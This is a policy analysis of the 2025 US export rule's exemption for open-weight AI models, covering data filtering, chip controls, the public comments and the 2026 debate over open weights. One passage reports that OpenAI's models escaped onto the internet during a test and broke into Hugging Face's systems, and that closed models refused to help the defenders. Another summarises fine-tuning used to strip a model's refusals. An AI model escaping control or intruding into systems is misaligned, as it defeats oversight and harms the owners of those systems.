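Developers who filter training data remove hazardous documents before training, so the model never learns from them. Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to change its behaviour. To undo filtering, the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which takes suitable data and some expertise. O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025 that filtering gives open models safeguards that are harder to remove.

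OpenAI's results with gpt-oss-120b are less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved that data. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss-120b was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

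That comparison mainly tested the effect of using less ordinary biology data, so it provides little evidence about thoroughly removing the most dangerous documents. Filtering is also limited because a model can look up facts it never learned. Much of the improvement in the altered gpt-oss-120b came from giving it a web browser. Filtering should therefore work best for knowledge that is hard to find or apply. It is less promising for preventing cyberattacks, because repairing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it.

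Tamper resistance means training a model so that later attempts to fine-tune it for harmful purposes fail or require far more resources. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method in 2024. Wallace and colleagues cite that method among the approaches developers will probably need to keep open releases safe as models improve, which suggests that they did not consider the problem solved. A regulator would have particular trouble relying on tamper resistance because evaluators can try only the attacks known at release, while the weights stay available to anyone who later invents a better one.

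A rule could instead have required the kind of test that OpenAI ran, in which the developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as possible. The developer could publish the model only if the altered version stayed below a stated level of danger. This would have limited how dangerous an exempt model could be, and applied the limit before release, the only time it would be useful. But at the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed, the computing alone could cost more than a million dollars, which a university laboratory, unlike OpenAI, can't afford.

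None of these conditions would have bound a developer in Beijing. *ABC-Bench* recommends stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA, a protection that works regardless of who publishes a model. A company that screens orders can refuse a dangerous sequence whether the customer designed it with an American model, a Chinese model or no model at all.

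## Objections that the rule still burdened open development

Open-model advocates and free-market critics thought the rule was too strict, even though it exempted published weights. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in its comment to BIS that developers would become cautious because the agency had taken the power to control weights and promised to keep monitoring open models. Most other critics objected to the chip controls, which the exemption did not relax. Those controls also affected open development, because developers need chips to train a model before they can publish it.

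### Fear of a later control

The risk that BIS would end the exemption could discourage a developer from training an open model even if BIS never acted. Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend $300 million training a model that it will publish in a year. If it sees a one-in-ten chance that BIS will end the exemption before then, and it could earn nothing from a closed model, its expected loss from that risk is $30 million. A company that could sell access to the model instead would lose much less.

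Cato's argument is therefore strongest for universities, foundations and start-ups that have no closed product. But few of them could have afforded a training run of 10^26 operations in 2025, and BIS had given no sign that it would control smaller open models without also controlling smaller closed ones. Most companies that could afford such a run already sold access to their models.

Commerce already had the power to add unpublished weights to the control list before the rule. NTIA had also warned that the government should be "prepared to act if heightened risks emerge", as Fortune (2024) reported. But NTIA can only advise, while BIS can impose controls, so developers had reason to take a similar warning from BIS more seriously.

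The Cato Institute also called the worldwide spread of American models a resource, because developers need data on how people around the world use them. This argument suits closed models better than open ones. When a hospital runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer learns nothing from its use. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can study the requests it receives. BIS did not restrict that kind of access, so the rule would have done little to cut off the data.

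### What other commenters told BIS

The docket lists 67 comments, and several commenters also published their views elsewhere. On 15 April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the rule "flawed" and asked BIS to rethink it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The association worried that complex, broad chip controls would make American chip companies less competitive. In a December 2024 letter published by SIIA (2024), it and four other technology trade groups had urged the Biden administration to reconsider its draft controls. That letter is poor evidence of what the groups thought about the exemption, because the leaked drafts were stricter on weights than the final rule.

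Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, argued in a Hacker News comment that the number of training operations was a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms would reduce the number needed and developers were turning to computation used after training. He wanted the government to regulate risky applications instead, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software. These are reasonable criticisms of the base threshold, but they apply to closed models, and his comment did not mention open weights.

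Kanan also warned that the rule could stifle small companies and academic researchers, but his own estimate of the computing required makes this unlikely. He estimated that reaching 10^26 operations would take more than 70,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for a month, and at that rate a university with 500 of them would need nearly twelve years.

Some readers misunderstood the rule, and that confusion could have discouraged releases. In the same discussion, Kanan described the rule as an export control on "releasing the weights" of large models, and another user asked whether it affected open source. A third user replied with the sentence in the preamble that exempted open weights. One online discussion is weak evidence, but universities tend to read export rules cautiously. The University of Washington's guidance, for example, is stricter than the definition of "published" that it explains.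 A cautious compliance office might have delayed a release that needed no licence.

Two commenters who worried about the dangers of AI supported the rule. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the administration to keep and strengthen it, mainly to stop China from obtaining advanced chips through other countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, also backed the framework in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), but proposed changing how BIS defined controlled models in relation to open-weight ones.

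These comments are a small part of the docket. They can't establish what developers of open models, or universities in general, told BIS.

### Working with foreign colleagues before publication

Open projects often share unfinished weights among people in several countries. The exemption for published weights did not cover this sharing, so the requirements for a model above the threshold depended on who received the weights and who employed the recipients. The exemption for permanent regular employees would probably not have applied to a visiting student or a contractor on a short project.

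| Recipient of the unpublished weights | What the developer would have needed |
|---|---|
| An Indian engineer on the permanent staff of an American company, working in California | No licence |
| An Indian student visiting an American university | Probably a licence |
| A university in Toronto | A licence, or the licence exception if the storage was secure |
| An American company's own office in Bangalore | A licence, or the licence exception if the storage was secure |
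| A university in Bangalore | A licence, which BIS would probably have refused |

It is also unclear how the rule would have applied to the student. BIS had said it would presume denial for end users headquartered outside the listed countries, but a person has no headquarters. The regulation does not specify whether BIS should treat the American university as the end user, which might have led to approval, or look at the student's nationality, which might not have.

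Scientists could have avoided these burdens by posting each unfinished version of a model online, where team members in Bangalore could download it along with everyone else. An academic team might be happy to do that, but a company would be giving its competitors a head start. Any team would also be releasing versions that nobody had yet tested for dangerous abilities. The rule therefore made it harder to share unfinished versions privately than to release them publicly, even though private sharing was safer.

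The most convincing objection to the exemption itself is that it did not cover unfinished weights sent abroad before release, though this was a problem for the future. By late 2026 the leading open models had probably all stayed below 10^26 operations. An American team training a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have sent its unfinished weights to Bangalore without a licence under 4E091.

BIS's general answer to complaints about uncertainty was that the Export Control Reform Act calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" but also flexible enough to adapt, according to the preamble in FR Tracker. BIS postponed compliance so that companies could study the rule and comment on it. The delay would have helped if BIS had then clarified the difficult cases, but it abandoned the rule before doing so.

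### Private fine-tuning and the supply of chips

Companies that privately fine-tuned open models faced a different uncertainty, because BIS had worded the test for derived models so loosely that law firms summarised it in conflicting ways. In AGORA's text, the section inviting developers to ask for a ruling mentioned only the moving threshold. A company could presumably still have asked about a fine-tuned model under the ordinary procedure, but BIS had not said what evidence to send.

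Hardly anyone would have needed to ask, because private versions of the open models of 2025 were far below the limits. The uncertainty might have mattered later to large companies building on much larger open models, but it would not have affected a start-up adapting Qwen to answer customers' questions.

The chip controls are a more serious matter because they applied regardless of a model's size or whether its developer planned to publish it. But BIS included an exception for small developers. According to AGORA, Licence Exception Low Processing Performance would have let a company outside the listed countries buy chips with a combined rating of up to 26.9 million units of processing performance each year without the seller needing a licence. The company had to sign a certificate and could not be based in Macau or a country under an arms embargo.

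That is about 1,700 H100 chips by the conversion CSIS used for country allocations. At the speed implied by DeepSeek's figures, these chips could do the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 in less than ten weeks, or DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about six and a half months. They would take more than five years to reach 10^26 operations. A start-up in Brazil or Poland could therefore have trained a good open model on the chips it could buy in one year, but it could not have kept up with the largest companies.

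A start-up that wanted more chips could have applied for a licence, with a presumption of approval until its country's allocation ran out. After that, BIS would have refused. The start-up would have competed for the allocation with cloud companies and perhaps its own government. The start-up could also have rented chips from a company in a listed country, because the limits on renting applied only to training models covered by 4E091.

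Chinese developers had no such options. They published nearly all the leading open models of 2025 and 2026, and BIS was refusing them advanced chips even before the rule. Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as calling the chip embargo the company's main constraint and saying that Chinese companies needed twice as much computing power to get the same results. The rule would probably have made chips harder to get by closing routes through other countries. The exemption would not have helped, since DeepSeek was already free to publish any model it trained.

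### Whether a judgement about risk protects less than a law

Some of the unease about the exemption came from BIS's reason for it. The law firm Milbank's note *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) described the exemption as reflecting the government's "present assessment" of the risks and benefits of open models. That assessment can change with new evidence or new officials.

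But BIS based the exemption on its existing practice as well as on that assessment. In the passage quoted on Hacker News, it said it was exempting open weights "consistent with its general practice", which is written into section 734.7. Officials could not have denied the exemption to one developer because they disliked its model or owners.

When BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, it also removed the exemption in that entry, but section 734.7 still kept published weights outside the EAR.

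Because the exemption was set by regulation rather than statute, BIS could have withdrawn it by amending section 734.7 with another interim final rule, without waiting for comments. Only Congress or the courts could have given developers protection that BIS could not remove. The critics were right that BIS could withdraw the exemption, but wrong if they thought it could do so without amending the regulation.

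The risk that the exemption would be withdrawn fell mainly on models that developers had not yet released. An amendment would not normally make an earlier upload unlawful, but a company halfway through training could not be sure that releasing its model would still be lawful.

A statute can also protect open developers less than this regulation did. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have four core duties, and those who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from two, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. They lose that exemption if the model poses a systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations. An open model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would have fallen outside 4E091 but would face all the European duties. Those duties are mostly about documentation and do not include a licence for each export, which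 limits the comparison, and European developers at least know where their exemption ends.

### American policy after the rule

The Trump administration was friendlier to open models from the start. Fortune noted in 2024 that JD Vance, then running for vice president, supported open-source AI and had warned that the heads of large technology companies wanted regulations that would entrench them. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* gave a broader reason for dropping the rule, saying its requirements would have stifled American innovation.

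In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued that start-ups could use open models without depending on a closed provider, and that organisations with sensitive data needed models they could run themselves. It also saw a strategic advantage in American open models becoming the standard in business and research abroad. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called for better access to computing power for start-ups and academics.

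This answered Cato's worry about official attitudes but did not change the law. BIS kept 4E091 in its regulations for another sixteen months. According to ComplexDiscovery, the president's June 2026 executive order on testing advanced models included a disclaimer that it did not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or releasing them. The disclaimer applied only to that order, and the same month Commerce used export law to restrict Anthropic's models.

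The dispute intensified after Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of improper distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 22 July nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, asked the president not to cut off American access to Chinese open models. They argued that a ban would raise their costs and strengthen a few large American providers.

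These proposals concerned foreign weights entering the United States. The 2025 rule covered exports, so its exemption in 4E091 would not have applied to them. Sanctions could stop American companies from dealing with Moonshot even if its weights were free for anyone to download.

### The July 2026 letter and the replies

Two days after the start-ups wrote, 25 companies and organisations published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The group also asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They wanted the government to use targeted measures against unlawful distillation and leave ordinary distillation alone.

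Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort behind the letter. The original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla, and 77 organisations had signed by 28 July, among them OpenAI and Google. The August version has about 270 names, including Amazon. Many signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Meta publishes open models. OpenAI and Google mainly sell closed models, so their support is more surprising, but the letter did not commit them to publishing anything.

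The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that its developer missed.

An incident that month gave the first argument some support. During a test, OpenAI's models had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because the leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. This was one case, and Hugging Face isn't a neutral source, since it hosts open models and signed the letter. But it illustrates how a closed provider's safeguards can block a defender in an emergency.

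Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identified Anthropic as the only leading AI laboratory that had declined to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July that it had never sought a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

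Amodei disagreed with the letter about safety. He thought broad access might help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where someone could quickly turn a virus into a weapon using common materials, while a defence took years to produce. The signatories drew their examples mainly from software, where defenders can sometimes fix a flaw within days, so both sides could be right about the field they had in mind.

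Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities. For a powerful open model, this would be a heavier burden than the 2025 rule, which required nothing of a developer before publication. The tests would also address the complaint that BIS had set no level of danger at which its exemption ended. Amodei acknowledged that they would have to be global to work, and so would need China's agreement.

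He also wanted tighter chip controls, partly because they would make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. He saw the burden on Chinese open developers as one of the controls' benefits.

In August, the administration reportedly excluded open-weight models from its voluntary testing scheme. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested officials might want more open models from American developers. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objected that the exclusion seemed to cover both the Chinese models many American companies use and American models from developers such as Meta and Reflection.
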